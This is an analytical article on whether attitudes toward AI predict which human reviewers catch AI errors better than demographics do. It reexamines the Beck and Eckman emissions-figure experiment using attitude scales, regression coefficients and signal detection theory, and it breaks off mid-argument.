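# Do attitudes toward AI predict who catches AI errors better than age, education and other demographics do?

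## What reviewers do, and how attitudes and errors are measured

In human review of AI output, a person called the reviewer decides whether to let an AI system's answer stand. For example, radiologists check scans that software has marked as suspicious, and content moderators check posts that a classifier has flagged as hate speech. Some reviewers catch many more errors than others. To predict who they will be, an organisation might look at demographic variables (age, sex, ethnicity, education), professional experience, or attitude toward AI, meaning how favourably a person regards AI and automation in general.

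Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Bias in the Loop*, from an experiment with 2,784 people, that attitudes predict a reviewer's performance better than demographics do. Judging that claim requires knowing what counts as a reviewer's error, how researchers measure an attitude, and what "better" means.

### A figure to accept or flag

One screen from an experiment by Beck and colleagues shows a simple case of the reviewer's job. The reviewer sees a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report. Above the table is the AI's reading, that 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, and the reviewer is asked whether this is correct. (Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 its purchased electricity, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions along the value chain.) The reviewer finds the Scope 3 row and the 2020 column, reads 533, and accepts. If the AI had returned 869, the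 2019 figure, the reviewer should have flagged it. That kind of error is easy to miss because the wrong number is also in the table, one column over.

The output is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or flags it, which makes four possible outcomes. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 figures, 5 of them wrong, so that the error rate is 25%:

| | AI output is right (15) | AI output is wrong (5) |
|---|---|---|
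| Reviewer accepts | 12 correct acceptances | 2 missed errors |
| Reviewer flags | 3 false flags | 3 caught errors |

Three measures follow.

- Accuracy is the share of all outputs that the reviewer judges correctly: (12 + 3) / 20 = 75%.
- The missed-error rate, which Beck and colleagues call undercorrection, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts: 2 / 5 = 40%.
- The false-flag rate, their overcorrection, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects: 3 / 15 = 20%.

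Accuracy alone can mislead badly. A second reviewer who accepts all 20 figures without looking also scores 75%, and catches nothing. The reason is plain once accuracy is written out in terms of the other two measures:

accuracy = 1 − (error rate × missed-error rate) − ((1 − error rate) × false-flag rate)

When most outputs are right, false flags lower a reviewer's accuracy far more than missed errors do. If the error rate rises to 75% and both reviewers behave as before, the careful one scores 65% and the careless one 25%. So a ranking of reviewers by accuracy in a study with many planted errors may not hold in an office where the AI is nearly always right.

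A missed error stays in the finished data, while a false flag wastes someone's time or, if the reviewer overwrites a correct figure with a wrong one, introduces a new error. A reviewer can lower the missed-error rate just by flagging more outputs, so a fuller analysis separates sensitivity (the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones) from the criterion (how much evidence a reviewer wants before flagging).

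Scores from short tasks also depend a good deal on luck. A person who would miss 40% of errors in the long run has about an 8% chance of catching all five in a set of five. This luck weakens the apparent link between scores and any trait of the reviewer, including attitude and age.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the output does not point out. A reviewer who accepts 869 for 2020 when 533 is visible in the right column may be showing it. A reviewer who checks five extracted figures and doesn't notice that the AI skipped a sixth may be showing it too, but the two-by-two table has no cell for that case because there was no output to accept or flag.

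To explain why people accept suggestions they could easily check, Beck and colleagues borrow from survey research, where a checker sees the code that an answer already has and confirms or changes it. In their explanation, people save effort by accepting a suggestion without working the case through. They use shortcuts such as first impressions, and let liking for a source, or familiarity with it, replace examination. They also expect a system to be logical, so they see a pattern in what may be a random error. A general attitude toward AI would affect checking through liking for the source, which is a reason to expect attitude to matter even when the right answer is a number printed in a table.

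Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to distrust an algorithm's decisions and prefer human ones. Beck and colleagues cite 2015 work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people who had seen an algorithm err turned against it even though it outperformed humans overall. An averse reviewer will flag some correct outputs but will probably also flag more of the wrong ones, so aversion can also help when the job is to find errors.

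Both tendencies can change within a person. In the research that Beck and colleagues review, people relied more on a system when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses, and task difficulty and knowledge of AI affected which tendency was stronger. The timing of the questionnaire therefore matters. Someone who has just caught four AI errors may well report a lower opinion of AI, in which case the error detection would have produced the attitude. Measuring attitudes before the task rules this out, but a third trait could still cause both the attitude and the error detection.

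Some missed errors come from a lack of knowledge rather than automation bias. A reviewer who does not know that Scope 2 means purchased electricity will accept wrong Scope 2 figures whatever they think of AI. To attribute an error to the AI's suggestion, a study needs a comparison group that does the same task without the suggestion.

### Measuring a general attitude

Researchers measure attitudes toward AI with short sets of statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such set, the ATTARI-12. It opens with a short explanation of what AI is, so that respondents rate roughly the same thing. Its twelve statements cover thoughts, feelings and intended behaviour, with two favourable and two unfavourable statements for each. *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a paper on survey research, prints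 the German version. In translation, the statements include one about thoughts (that artificial intelligence will improve the world), one about feelings ("I have strong negative emotions toward artificial intelligence") and one about behaviour ("I want to use technologies based on artificial intelligence"). Researchers reverse the scores on the unfavourable statements, so that a high total means a favourable attitude.

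Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently each person answers the questionnaire's different statements. In practice it runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more consistent answers, and Stein and colleagues found an alpha of 0.93 among 490 American online workers. Retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions, was 0.80 among 150 German students who answered again about a month later. An attitude that stable can plausibly affect work done a week or two after the questionnaire. Scores were almost uncorrelated with a measure of the wish to look good (0.04), but they correlated with attitudes toward voice assistants (0.60) and robots (0.68).

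Twelve statements are a lot for a survey that also covers other subjects. Novotny, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring public opinion towards artificial intelligence*, developed a six-item scale and tested it on internet panels of 1,001 people in Germany and 3,091 in the United States. They found that a single factor fitted the answers very well and that the scores predicted acceptance of several AI applications. Beck and colleagues used this scale with seven answer options per statement and averaged the six answers to get a score. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary and so weaker evidence than the article itself, gives an alpha of 0.95 and describes the statements as adaptations from the ATTARI-12, two each for thoughts, feelings and behaviour. An alpha that high from six statements implies an average correlation of about 0.76 between them, so people must answer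 them all in much the same way.

According to the same summary, none of the six statements is reverse-scored. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, and they score as favourable to AI on a scale without unfavourable statements. Stein and colleagues could check for such effects because half of their statements are unfavourable, and they traced about 21% of the variance that the items shared to wording. If the summary is right, the lack of reverse-scored statements matters more for the study of reviewers than for opinion polling. When reviewers are shown an AI's figure and asked whether it is correct, a habit of saying yes could lead them to accept the figure as well as agree with the statements, whatever they think of AI.

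Many of the "sceptical" people in a sample like Stein and colleagues' are close to neutral, and are sceptical only by comparison with the enthusiasts in the sample. The online workers in that sample averaged 3.66 on a scale whose neutral point is 3, with a standard deviation of 0.83. If the scores roughly followed a normal curve, the bottom quarter scored below about 3.1.

Researchers also disagree about whether a single score can adequately measure attitudes toward AI. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) scores favourable and unfavourable opinions separately. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* used this scale and quotes the positive statement that AI systems "can help people feel happier" and the negative statement "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". Stein and colleagues object that acceptance and fear are opposite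 ends of a single dimension. *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* keeps the two halves in a ten-item version and treats public ambivalence as something a scale should measure. The distinction matters because a single score would be equally middling for a person who expects great benefits and great harms and for one who has never thought about AI, and there is no obvious reason to expect these two people to check AI output in the same way.

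A general attitude is easily confused with several neighbouring things.

Trust in one system is narrower than a general attitude toward AI. A person may think well of AI and still distrust the extraction tool that failed yesterday. In *Can We Assess Attitudes Toward AI with Single Items*, Montag and Ali therefore measured trust in ChatGPT separately from general attitudes. Reliance differs from both because it means following a system's advice, whatever the person reports on a questionnaire.

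AI knowledge is what people understand about AI or can do with it. *MAILS -- Meta AI Literacy Scale* (2023) has respondents rate their own abilities from 0 to 10 and measures attitude with a different questionnaire. Because the abilities are self-rated, not tested, confident people may rate themselves too high.

AI use counts as experience rather than attitude. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) has one question on how much people have engaged with tools such as ChatGPT and four on their opinion of AI. But one of those four is "I think I will use AI technology in the future", which a heavy user will endorse almost as a statement of fact. *The Artificial Intelligence Experience and Attitude Survey (AIEAS)* (Gnambs, Griese and Zinn, 2025) distinguishes the two more clearly, with separate measures of awareness, experience, attitude and intended use.

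These distinctions matter because the traits are related. Novotny and colleagues found that people with more favourable attitudes also had higher digital competency. Competence might help a reviewer catch errors, while enthusiasm might lead the same reviewer to overlook them. A study that measures only attitude would then capture the net effect of both.

### How attitudes differ by age and sex

Attitudes toward AI are also related to demographics, which makes it harder to compare the two as predictors. Stein and colleagues say earlier research found more concern about AI among women, older people, ethnic minorities and people with less education. Their own data only partly support this. Among the 490 online workers, neither age (a correlation of −0.04 with favourable attitudes) nor sex (−0.09, with women slightly less favourable) was statistically significantly related to attitude. In a later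 sample of 298, older people were somewhat less favourable (−0.12), and sex again made no significant difference. OwnYourAI reports that older people and women were more sceptical in the German data of Novotny and colleagues. Together, these results suggest a weak tendency for older people to be more sceptical, and an even less certain one for women.

If older reviewers catch more errors partly because they are more sceptical, a regression that includes both age and attitude will count that part of the effect under attitude and only the rest under age. The result is correct as far as it goes, but finding that age matters little once attitude is in the model does not mean that age is a poor guide to who catches errors. Because age can shape attitude but not the reverse, the part of the effect that runs through attitude is also an effect of age.

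In samples like those of Stein and colleagues, the overlap of attitude with age and sex complicates the comparison but does not invalidate it. Suppose a rise of one standard deviation in favourable attitude increased missed errors by 0.20 standard deviations. With a correlation of −0.12 between age and attitude, the part of age's effect that runs through attitude would be −0.12 × 0.20, or about −0.02 standard deviations, which is negligible. The overlap could be larger in a workforce where, say, the young staff are all engineers.

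### What "predicts better" can mean

Researchers can compare predictors in at least three ways, and the answers need not agree.

One way to compare attitudes with demographics as predictors is by the size of their effects. A standardised coefficient is the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same. This works well for attitude scores and age in years, but poorly for ethnicity, because each group has its own coefficient relative to a baseline group the researchers chose. The average scores of the top and bottom quarters of a normally distributed scale are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so a comparison of those quarters makes an effect look about two and a half times as large as the effect of one standard deviation. Measurement noise, on the other hand, makes attitudes look like weaker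 predictors. People know their age, but an attitude score with a retest reliability of 0.80 contains enough noise to shrink its observed correlations by about a tenth.

Another way to compare predictors is to measure how much variance each explains after the others are already in the model. Stein and colleagues did this in their third study, although they were predicting attitudes toward AI, not error detection. Age and sex explained 2% of the variance in attitudes, and five broad personality traits added 8 percentage points. Three "dark" traits, including psychopathy, then added less than 1 point, and a general readiness to believe in conspiracies added 4. The amount a predictor adds depends on the order of entry. Psychopathy correlated with attitude on its own (−0.12), but it also correlated at −0.50 with agreeableness, one of the five traits already in the model, so adding it explained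 little more. A fair comparison of attitudes and demographics therefore needs two analyses, one that adds attitudes after demographics and one that adds demographics after attitudes.

An organisation choosing reviewers needs to know whether attitudes or demographics better predict how new people will perform. Adding a variable never lowers the variance explained in the existing sample, even if the variable is pure noise, so a model with many demographic categories can fit a lot of noise. Stein and colleagues' full model used eleven predictors for 298 people and explained 14% of the variance, or about 11% after the usual correction for the number of predictors. A more direct test is to estimate the model on some reviewers and predict the missed errors of others, because a predictor with a convincing coefficient can still do little to sort new applicants.

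Statistical significance can't settle these comparisons, because a p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the precision of its estimate, and precision depends on the sample. A correlation of 0.05 is not significant among 300 people but is clearly significant among 3,000, though it is equally weak in both. Group sizes matter too. In a sample of 2,000 with equal numbers of men and women, a sex difference can be significant at less than half the size needed for a difference between an ethnic minority of 100 and everyone else. A table of results could therefore show a significant effect of sex and no significant effect of ethnicity even when the ethnic difference is larger.

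In the same study by Stein and colleagues, ranking predictors by coefficient size gives a different order from ranking them by significance. Agreeableness had the largest coefficient in the final model (0.27), followed by conspiracy belief (−0.22) and age (−0.17), and all three were significant. Conspiracy belief had the strongest significance test, because agreeableness overlaps heavily with the other personality traits, which makes its coefficient less precise. The coefficients for conspiracy belief and age differ in size by 0.05, less than the standard error of either (about 0.06), so these data cannot establish which of the two predicts attitudes more strongly. Similarly, to show that attitude predicts who catches errors better than age does, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects, not just report that one is significant and the other is not.

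## An experiment with 2,784 people checking emissions figures

Comparing attitudes with demographics requires a study that measures both in the same reviewers and counts their errors on the same task. Beck and colleagues ran such a study, posted a preprint in September 2025, and published the final article in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, with the same main claims in milder words. They wrote in the preprint's abstract that people favourable to automation showed "dangerous overreliance", and changed this in the article's abstract to "more often accepted incorrect AI suggestions". An earlier draft, in Beck's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), includes the full table of regression coefficients, which the preprint shows only as dots on a plot.

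### Recruiting the reviewers

The researchers recruited reviewers on Prolific, a website where members do short tasks for pay. For £0.75, 3,187 US residents filled in a six-statement scale of attitudes toward AI. As a group they matched the adult population in age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers waited a week to keep the questionnaire from influencing the checking, then invited all of them to a seemingly unrelated job, checking emissions figures for £1.95. Half of the reviewers had already done 523 or more tasks on the site, so probably few still had the six statements about AI in mind.

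The researchers planned to recruit at least 2,750 reviewers, all with an attitude score. Only 1,230 (39%) of the people surveyed came back, so the researchers filled the remaining places with Prolific members who had not taken the survey. The final sample of 2,784 was large enough to compare the experimental conditions as planned, but 56% of the reviewers had no attitude score.

### Ten tables, seven of them scored

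Each reviewer went through three screens of instructions and two worked examples, then saw the same ten tables from company reports. Every table came with a figure "according to the AI", which the reviewer had to accept or flag.

The researchers wrote the figures themselves instead of using an AI, a setup called a Wizard of Oz design, which let them decide exactly where the errors would be. They copied the kinds of error that language models had made in an earlier project on the same sort of reports, for which experts had established the right answers. Some wrong figures came from the wrong year or the wrong scope, some had garbled digits, and some were invented. Others broke one of the definition rules printed at the bottom of every screen, which required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount, not a percentage.

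Every reviewer saw the same three tables first. The researchers left these out of the scores because their figures were part of the experimental manipulation. The other seven tables followed in random order, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one. A reviewer's missed-error rate is therefore based on four judgments and can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, while the false-flag rate is based on three.

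### Extra work, early errors and a bonus

The researchers varied three features of the task at random, which gave eight versions.

Half of the reviewers had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged a figure. The researchers expected the extra work to discourage flagging, and these reviewers did flag fewer figures. They missed more errors and raised fewer false flags. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% for the others (p = 0.028), but a regression that adjusted for other variables showed no difference.

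Accuracy hardly changed because the requirement had two opposing effects that cancelled out. Averaged over the other two manipulations, the dissertation's coefficients imply that the requirement would raise a missed-error rate of 30% to about 35% and cut a false-flag rate of 35% to about 28%. Over four wrong and three right figures, that comes to 0.2 more missed errors and 0.2 fewer false flags. The regression also controls for the time each reviewer spent. But Beck mentions that the requirement itself made people spend longer, and spending longer went with higher accuracy, so the adjustment may have removed a small real benefit. Since the researchers assigned the requirement at random, the unadjusted gain of 2 points, or one extra correct judgment in fifty, is probably the better estimate of its overall effect.

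The first three figures were either all right or all wrong, to test whether first impressions of the AI would carry over. These early figures did not measurably affect performance on the remaining seven tables, even after the researchers excluded people who had given the same answer on all ten. The researchers suggest that people may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each figure afresh. Another possible explanation is that some reviewers overlooked the early errors, and so had no reason to think less of the AI.

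Half of the reviewers also learned, just before starting, that the most accurate 10% would get a £0.75 bonus. The offer made no meaningful difference. The researchers point out that the sum was small and most people could expect not to win it, but they also think reviewers may already have been doing their best.

In a one-line summary on Stephanie Eckman's website, Beck and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that "who does the reviewing matters more than how the AI performs." The experiment can't establish that, because only the first three figures differed between reviewers, and everyone's score came from seven figures with the same four errors. The researchers would have had to vary the AI's performance on the scored tables as well to compare its influence with the reviewer's.

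### Which errors people caught

Reviewers caught 82% of the garbled or invented figures and about 77% of those taken from a table cell for the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke a definition rule.

Reviewers made the opposite mistake on one table, from a BlackBerry report. The figure shown was right, but only 21% of reviewers judged it correctly, and the rest flagged it. Recognising that it was right required knowing that a company can report emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, using either the electricity contracts it has signed (market-based) or the average emissions of the local grid (location-based).

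The BlackBerry table was probably one of the three correct figures among the seven scored. If so, it alone added about 26 percentage points to the average false-flag rate. Much of the measured overcorrection would then reflect unfamiliarity with emissions accounting and have little to do with participants' opinions of AI. Beck and colleagues chose the task partly because it seemed to require no specialist knowledge, and they concede that a different report might have been more informative.

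The catch rates for garbled figures and broken rules are 51 points apart. No difference between sceptical and favourable reviewers comes near that.

### Sceptical and favourable reviewers

The researchers sorted the 1,230 reviewers with attitude scores into four equal groups by score. The two more sceptical groups flagged more figures than the two more favourable groups. They raised more false flags but missed fewer errors, and with four wrong figures to three right ones, their overall accuracy was higher. The pattern held in a regression that adjusted for sex, ethnicity, age, time on task and the three experimental manipulations.

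In the dissertation, Beck divided the scores at the median rather than into quarters and estimated how much each characteristic changes the log-odds of an error. A coefficient of 0.323 for missed errors, for example, multiplies the odds by e^0.323, or 1.38. If sceptical reviewers miss 30% of errors, their odds of missing one are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. The odds for favourable reviewers are then 0.43 × 1.38 = 0.59, so they miss 37% of errors, or one more for every 14 wrong figures. The difference in accuracy is smaller, about 69% against 66%.

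The table below gives the main coefficients from his model of 2,738 reviewers. Standard errors are in brackets, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05. The last column converts the coefficient for missed errors into a rate, on the assumption that the comparison group misses 30%.

| Group and comparison group | Accuracy | Missed errors | Missed-error rate (comparison group: 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude at or above the median v below | −0.121 (0.041)* | 0.323 (0.075)* | 37% |
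| No attitude score v below the median | −0.120 (0.036)* | 0.246 (0.066)* | 35% |
| Men v women | 0.063 (0.027)* | −0.049 (0.049) | 29% |
| Aged 35–54 v 18–34 | 0.084 (0.030)* | −0.214 (0.055)* | 26% |
| Aged 55 and over v 18–34 | 0.058 (0.038) | −0.132 (0.069) | 27% |
| Black v Asian American | −0.347 (0.063)* | 0.743 (0.116)* | 47% |
| White v Asian American | −0.099 (0.055) | 0.247 (0.104)* | 35% |
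| Second-fastest quarter v fastest | 0.273 (0.037)* | −0.551 (0.067)* | 20% |
| Slowest quarter v fastest | 0.281 (0.038)* | −0.634 (0.069)* | 19% |

The people without attitude scores were as inaccurate as the favourable half, and on missed errors they were also closer to the favourable half than to the sceptical half. This is puzzling, because their results should fall about halfway between the two if they held the same range of views as the people surveyed. Beck and colleagues treat the people without scores as a useful reference, because an organisation that hires reviewers online without surveying them first would get people like these.

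Any of three things would explain the newcomers' results, and only the first has to do with attitudes. The newcomers may have liked AI more. The people with attitude scores may have been unusually diligent, since all of them had accepted a second invitation after a week and 61% of the people surveyed had not. The survey's questions about AI may even have made them more watchful a week later, although the researchers designed the delay to prevent this.

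### Age, sex and ethnicity

Men were slightly more accurate than women, equivalent to about 70% accuracy against 69%, mainly because they flagged fewer correct figures as errors. They did not miss significantly fewer errors. With four outcomes and some twenty coefficients for each, a few results at this level of significance would turn up by chance.

Age had a clearer effect. Reviewers aged 35 to 54 were more accurate than those under 35, flagged more figures and missed fewer errors. In the preprint, reviewers aged 55 and over also flagged more figures and missed fewer errors than the youngest group, but they were not significantly more accurate. In the dissertation's model, the difference in missed errors between the oldest and youngest groups was just short of significant.

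The largest demographic difference was between ethnic groups. Black reviewers flagged fewer figures, missed more errors and were less accurate than Asian American reviewers, the study's baseline group. White reviewers and those in the "other" category also missed more errors than Asian Americans did, but their accuracy was not significantly lower.

The data don't show that these ethnic differences are related to AI. The model doesn't include education, income, experience with tables of figures or the device people used, and any of these could differ between the groups recruited through Prolific. The data don't show that the age difference is related to AI either. Someone in their forties may have read more company reports than a 22-year-old.

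### Were attitudes the strongest predictor?

In the journal abstract, Beck and colleagues call attitudes "the strongest predictor of performance, surpassing demographic factors in importance". This goes further than the hypotheses they registered in advance. The relevant one was that attitudes would affect accuracy and correction rates, with no mention of demographics. The abstract of the dissertation's draft doesn't rank the predictors either. The claim there is only that characteristics "beyond standard demographics" affect how people deal with AI suggestions.

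Between the two drafts, the researchers also replaced the model's median split with quarters and moved the interactions between experimental conditions to a separate check. But neither the dissertation nor the preprint includes a test of whether attitude has a larger effect than age, sex or ethnicity. The ranking seems to come from looking at the plotted coefficients, which depend heavily on how the researchers divided each variable into groups.

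The largest coefficient for missed errors in the dissertation's table is 1.599, for people whose age is missing, but the researchers rightly decline to interpret it because the group is so small. The next largest is the difference between Black and Asian American reviewers, at 0.743, followed by time on task. The coefficient for attitude is 0.323. The ethnic coefficient is 0.42 larger, which is about three times the standard error of the difference if the two estimates are roughly independent. A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, although picking the largest of several ethnic comparisons somewhat overstates the role of ethnicity.

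These data can't show that attitude has a stronger effect than age on missed errors. Attitude has the larger coefficient (0.323 against 0.214 for the 35–54 group), but the difference is only 1.2 standard errors. The same holds for accuracy, where the coefficients for attitude, age and sex are 0.121, 0.084 and 0.063.

Splitting reviewers at the median attitude treats mild and strong sceptics alike, so it could understate how strongly attitude is related to missed errors. If missed errors rose steadily with favourable attitudes, the most favourable quarter would differ from the most sceptical by about 0.51 on the same scale. That would be much larger than the difference for age and about equal to the difference between Black and White reviewers (0.743 − 0.247, or about 0.50), but smaller than the difference between Black and Asian American reviewers. However, the preprint describes a contrast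 between the lower two quarters and the upper two, which looks more like a step at the median than a steady rise. If so, comparing the extreme quarters would add little.

Coefficients also ignore how many people each comparison involves. A large gap that affects a small group explains little of the variation in a whole workforce. For a predictor that splits people into two groups, the variance it explains on the log-odds scale is

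share of people in one group × share in the other × (gap between them)²

For attitude this gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.323², or 0.026, among people with scores. Suppose that one reviewer in eight was Black, roughly as in the US adult population, and that the gap between Black reviewers and everyone else was about 0.5. Then ethnicity explains 0.125 × 0.875 × 0.5², or 0.027, which is about the same. Age explains about 0.008 if the three age groups were equally large, and sex explains almost nothing. If the effect rises steadily with attitude, a finer measure of attitude might explain 50% more than the median split does. Attitude therefore explains considerably more than age or sex, but whether it explains more than ethnicity depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the published figures.

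Time on task is a stronger predictor than any of these, at about 0.07. The fastest quarter of reviewers did much worse than everyone else, while the other three quarters differed little from one another. This may be why Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between total time and accuracy (below 0.04), even though time has some of the largest coefficients in the model. A correlation measures how steadily accuracy rises with time, and here accuracy jumps once and then levels off. A few people leaving a screen open during a break would weaken the correlation further.

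Unlike attitudes and demographics, the time an applicant takes can't be known until the applicant has done some work. Including time in the model also affects the comparison between the other two. If older or more sceptical reviewers catch more errors partly because they check more slowly, that part of the effect is included in the coefficient for time. Attitude and age could then both have larger total effects than their coefficients suggest, possibly by different proportions.

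Neither the preprint nor the dissertation tests how well attitudes or demographics predict the performance of new reviewers, or reports how much explained variance each set of predictors adds.

A test on new reviewers would also be limited by the task's length, since it has only four scored errors. If these were one of each kind, and every reviewer had the same chance of catching each kind, equal to its reported catch rate, luck alone would give their missed-error rates a standard deviation of about 0.21. The predictions of Beck's model, with all its variables, are typically off by 0.26. Comparing the squares of these numbers suggests that luck could account for about two thirds of the variance the model leaves unexplained. Averages over hundreds of people can still reveal a difference between groups, but four errors are too few to identify a good reviewer, and no questionnaire could predict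 such a noisy score well.

The experiment's model also omits education and professional experience, which an employer might want to compare with attitudes. The only demographics it includes are age, sex and ethnicity, and the dissertation's own coefficients for ethnicity point against the claim that attitudes are the better predictor.

### Doubting the AI or reading the table

The researchers randomly assigned the typing requirement, the early errors and the bonus, but they could not randomly assign attitudes toward AI. Although they measured attitudes a week earlier, another trait could still cause both the scepticism and the better error detection. Someone who works with figures all day may have seen chatbots get them wrong, and may also be good at finding the right row in a table. Such a person would score as sceptical and catch more errors even if scepticism itself didn't help people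 catch them.

Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Novotny and colleagues found that people with favourable attitudes had higher digital competence, so if competence helps with emissions tables, it should have put the sceptics in this experiment at a disadvantage. The sceptics' advantage also remained after the model adjusted for time spent on the task, so spending longer doesn't fully explain it. But digital competence is not the same as care with numbers, and two people who each spend nine minutes on ten tables may not check them equally carefully.

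A habit of agreeing, with the attitude statements as well as with the AI's figures, could also produce the pattern.

The most useful addition would be a group that checks the same tables without AI, but Beck and colleagues say they were unable to include one. If sceptics had done better in that group too, the way they read tables would explain the result. It would also help to have a group that saw the same figures attributed to a human colleague. If attitude toward AI predicted missed errors only when the figures supposedly came from an AI, the case that attitude itself matters would be much stronger, because a general habit of agreeing or a general skill with tables should affect the results whoever supplied the figures.

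The preprint reports catch rates for each kind of error only for all reviewers together. Breaking these rates down by reviewers' attitudes toward AI would also be informative, and would need no new data. Doubt about the AI should help most with errors that a second look can reveal, such as a figure from the neighbouring column, and much less when the reviewer does not understand the rule.

The researchers are cautious about applying the results elsewhere because they studied one kind of task and one crowd of online workers. They expect that experts, student assistants or volunteers might behave quite differently. They also note that ten tables may be too few for fatigue to show. Someone who checks figures all day might start to accept them more readily, whatever they think of AI. The researchers could not check whether performance changed even during this short task, because the software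 did not record the order in which each person saw the tables.

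## Do sceptical reviewers recognise errors better, or flag more of everything?

In the emissions experiment, sceptical reviewers caught more wrong figures and rejected more correct ones. Someone who flagged more of everything, without reading the tables any better, would produce the same pattern. An organisation that wants people who can recognise errors therefore needs to know how much of the sceptics' advantage comes from recognising errors and how much from being readier to flag figures.

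Signal detection theory is a statistical account of how people make yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. It distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer tells errors from correct output, from the criterion, which is how readily they flag any output as wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using the theory to study people who oversee AI. They argue that effective oversight requires reliable error detection, which depends on the overseer's sensitivity and criterion, which they call response bias.

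Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, but researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can sort those outputs into right and wrong. Emissions figures don't have this problem. Langer and colleagues also expect features of the task, the system and the person to affect both sensitivity and response bias. An attitude toward AI is a feature of the person and could plausibly affect either one, since a sceptic might look harder at each figure or might just need less evidence before flagging it.

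### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that every output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, though some look fine, and some correct outputs look odd. The reviewer flags an output when their suspicion exceeds a personal cut-off.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies the basic version of the model to people working with automated classifiers. In this version, a reviewer's suspicion follows one normal curve for right outputs and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A reviewer with a negative c flags outputs on weaker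 evidence than one with a positive c.

Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but two observable shares are enough to estimate both quantities. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags (1 minus the missed-error rate) and F the share of right outputs that the reviewer flags (the false-flag rate). Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer who flags 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of right ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. One who flags 84% of both catches just as many errors, but has a d′ of 0.

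### Two invented reviewers

Suppose a sceptical and a favourable reviewer have the following rates, invented for the example:

| | Sceptic | Favourable reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged (H) | 75% | 65% |
| Right outputs flagged (F) | 35% | 25% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy when 4 of 7 outputs are wrong | 70.7% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy when 5% of outputs are wrong | 65.5% | 74.5% |

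The sceptical reviewer and the favourable one are equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones, but the sceptic flags more. In an experiment like Beck and colleagues', where four of the seven figures were wrong, the sceptic would look slightly better, but in an office where 5% of the AI's outputs are wrong, the favourable reviewer would be 9 points more accurate.

The order reverses at an error rate that depends only on the differences between the reviewers. Call the error rate e, the sceptic's lead in errors caught ΔH and the sceptic's excess of false flags ΔF. The sceptic gains e × ΔH in accuracy from the extra catches and loses (1 − e) × ΔF to the extra false flags. Setting the two equal gives the break-even error rate:

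e = ΔF / (ΔH + ΔF)

Here that is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10), or 50%. The sceptic is more accurate when more than half of the outputs are wrong, and the favourable reviewer is more accurate when fewer are.

Accuracy treats both mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. Among 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, the sceptic catches 5 more errors than the favourable reviewer and raises 95 more false flags. The sceptic is therefore the better choice only if a missed error costs more than 19 times as much as a false flag. In general, the threshold is

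(1 − e) / e × ΔF / ΔH

A ratio of nineteen is plausible if checking a false flag takes two minutes and a missed error ends up in a published dataset. But someone has to estimate the ratio for the specific job, and they can't get it from a questionnaire about AI.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who already have their own answer and must decide whether to take the AI's. When person and AI are about equally accurate, a neutral criterion works best. When the AI is more accurate, people do better if they lean toward accepting its advice. As AI improves, a low threshold for flagging therefore harms a reviewer's performance more, even if their ability to recognise errors stays the same.

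### Recognition and flagging in the emissions data

Beck and colleagues analysed missed errors and false flags separately and didn't calculate d′. The regression table in Beck's dissertation has coefficients for both, which allows a rough estimate. The model's baseline reviewer is an Asian American woman under 35, from the fastest quarter of reviewers. She didn't have to type corrections, saw three correct figures first and wasn't offered a bonus. If her attitude score is below the median, the model predicts that she flags 68% of wrong figures and 37% of correct ones. If it is at or above the median, the predicted rates are 61% and 35%.

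These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.80 for the sceptic and 0.68 for the favourable reviewer, with criteria of −0.08 and 0.06 respectively. On this estimate, sceptics recognise errors somewhat better and also flag more readily. About two thirds of their lead in errors caught comes from their lower criterion and one third from their higher sensitivity.

The difference in criterion is well established, at about 4 standard errors from zero. The difference in sensitivity (d′), 0.13, is less certain. Its standard error depends on how missed errors and false flags correlate across reviewers. The sizes of the prediction errors in Beck's four models imply a correlation of about −0.27, which puts the difference in sensitivity about 2.6 standard errors from zero. That would normally count as significant.

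However, two features of the experiment could make a difference in flagging look like one in recognition.

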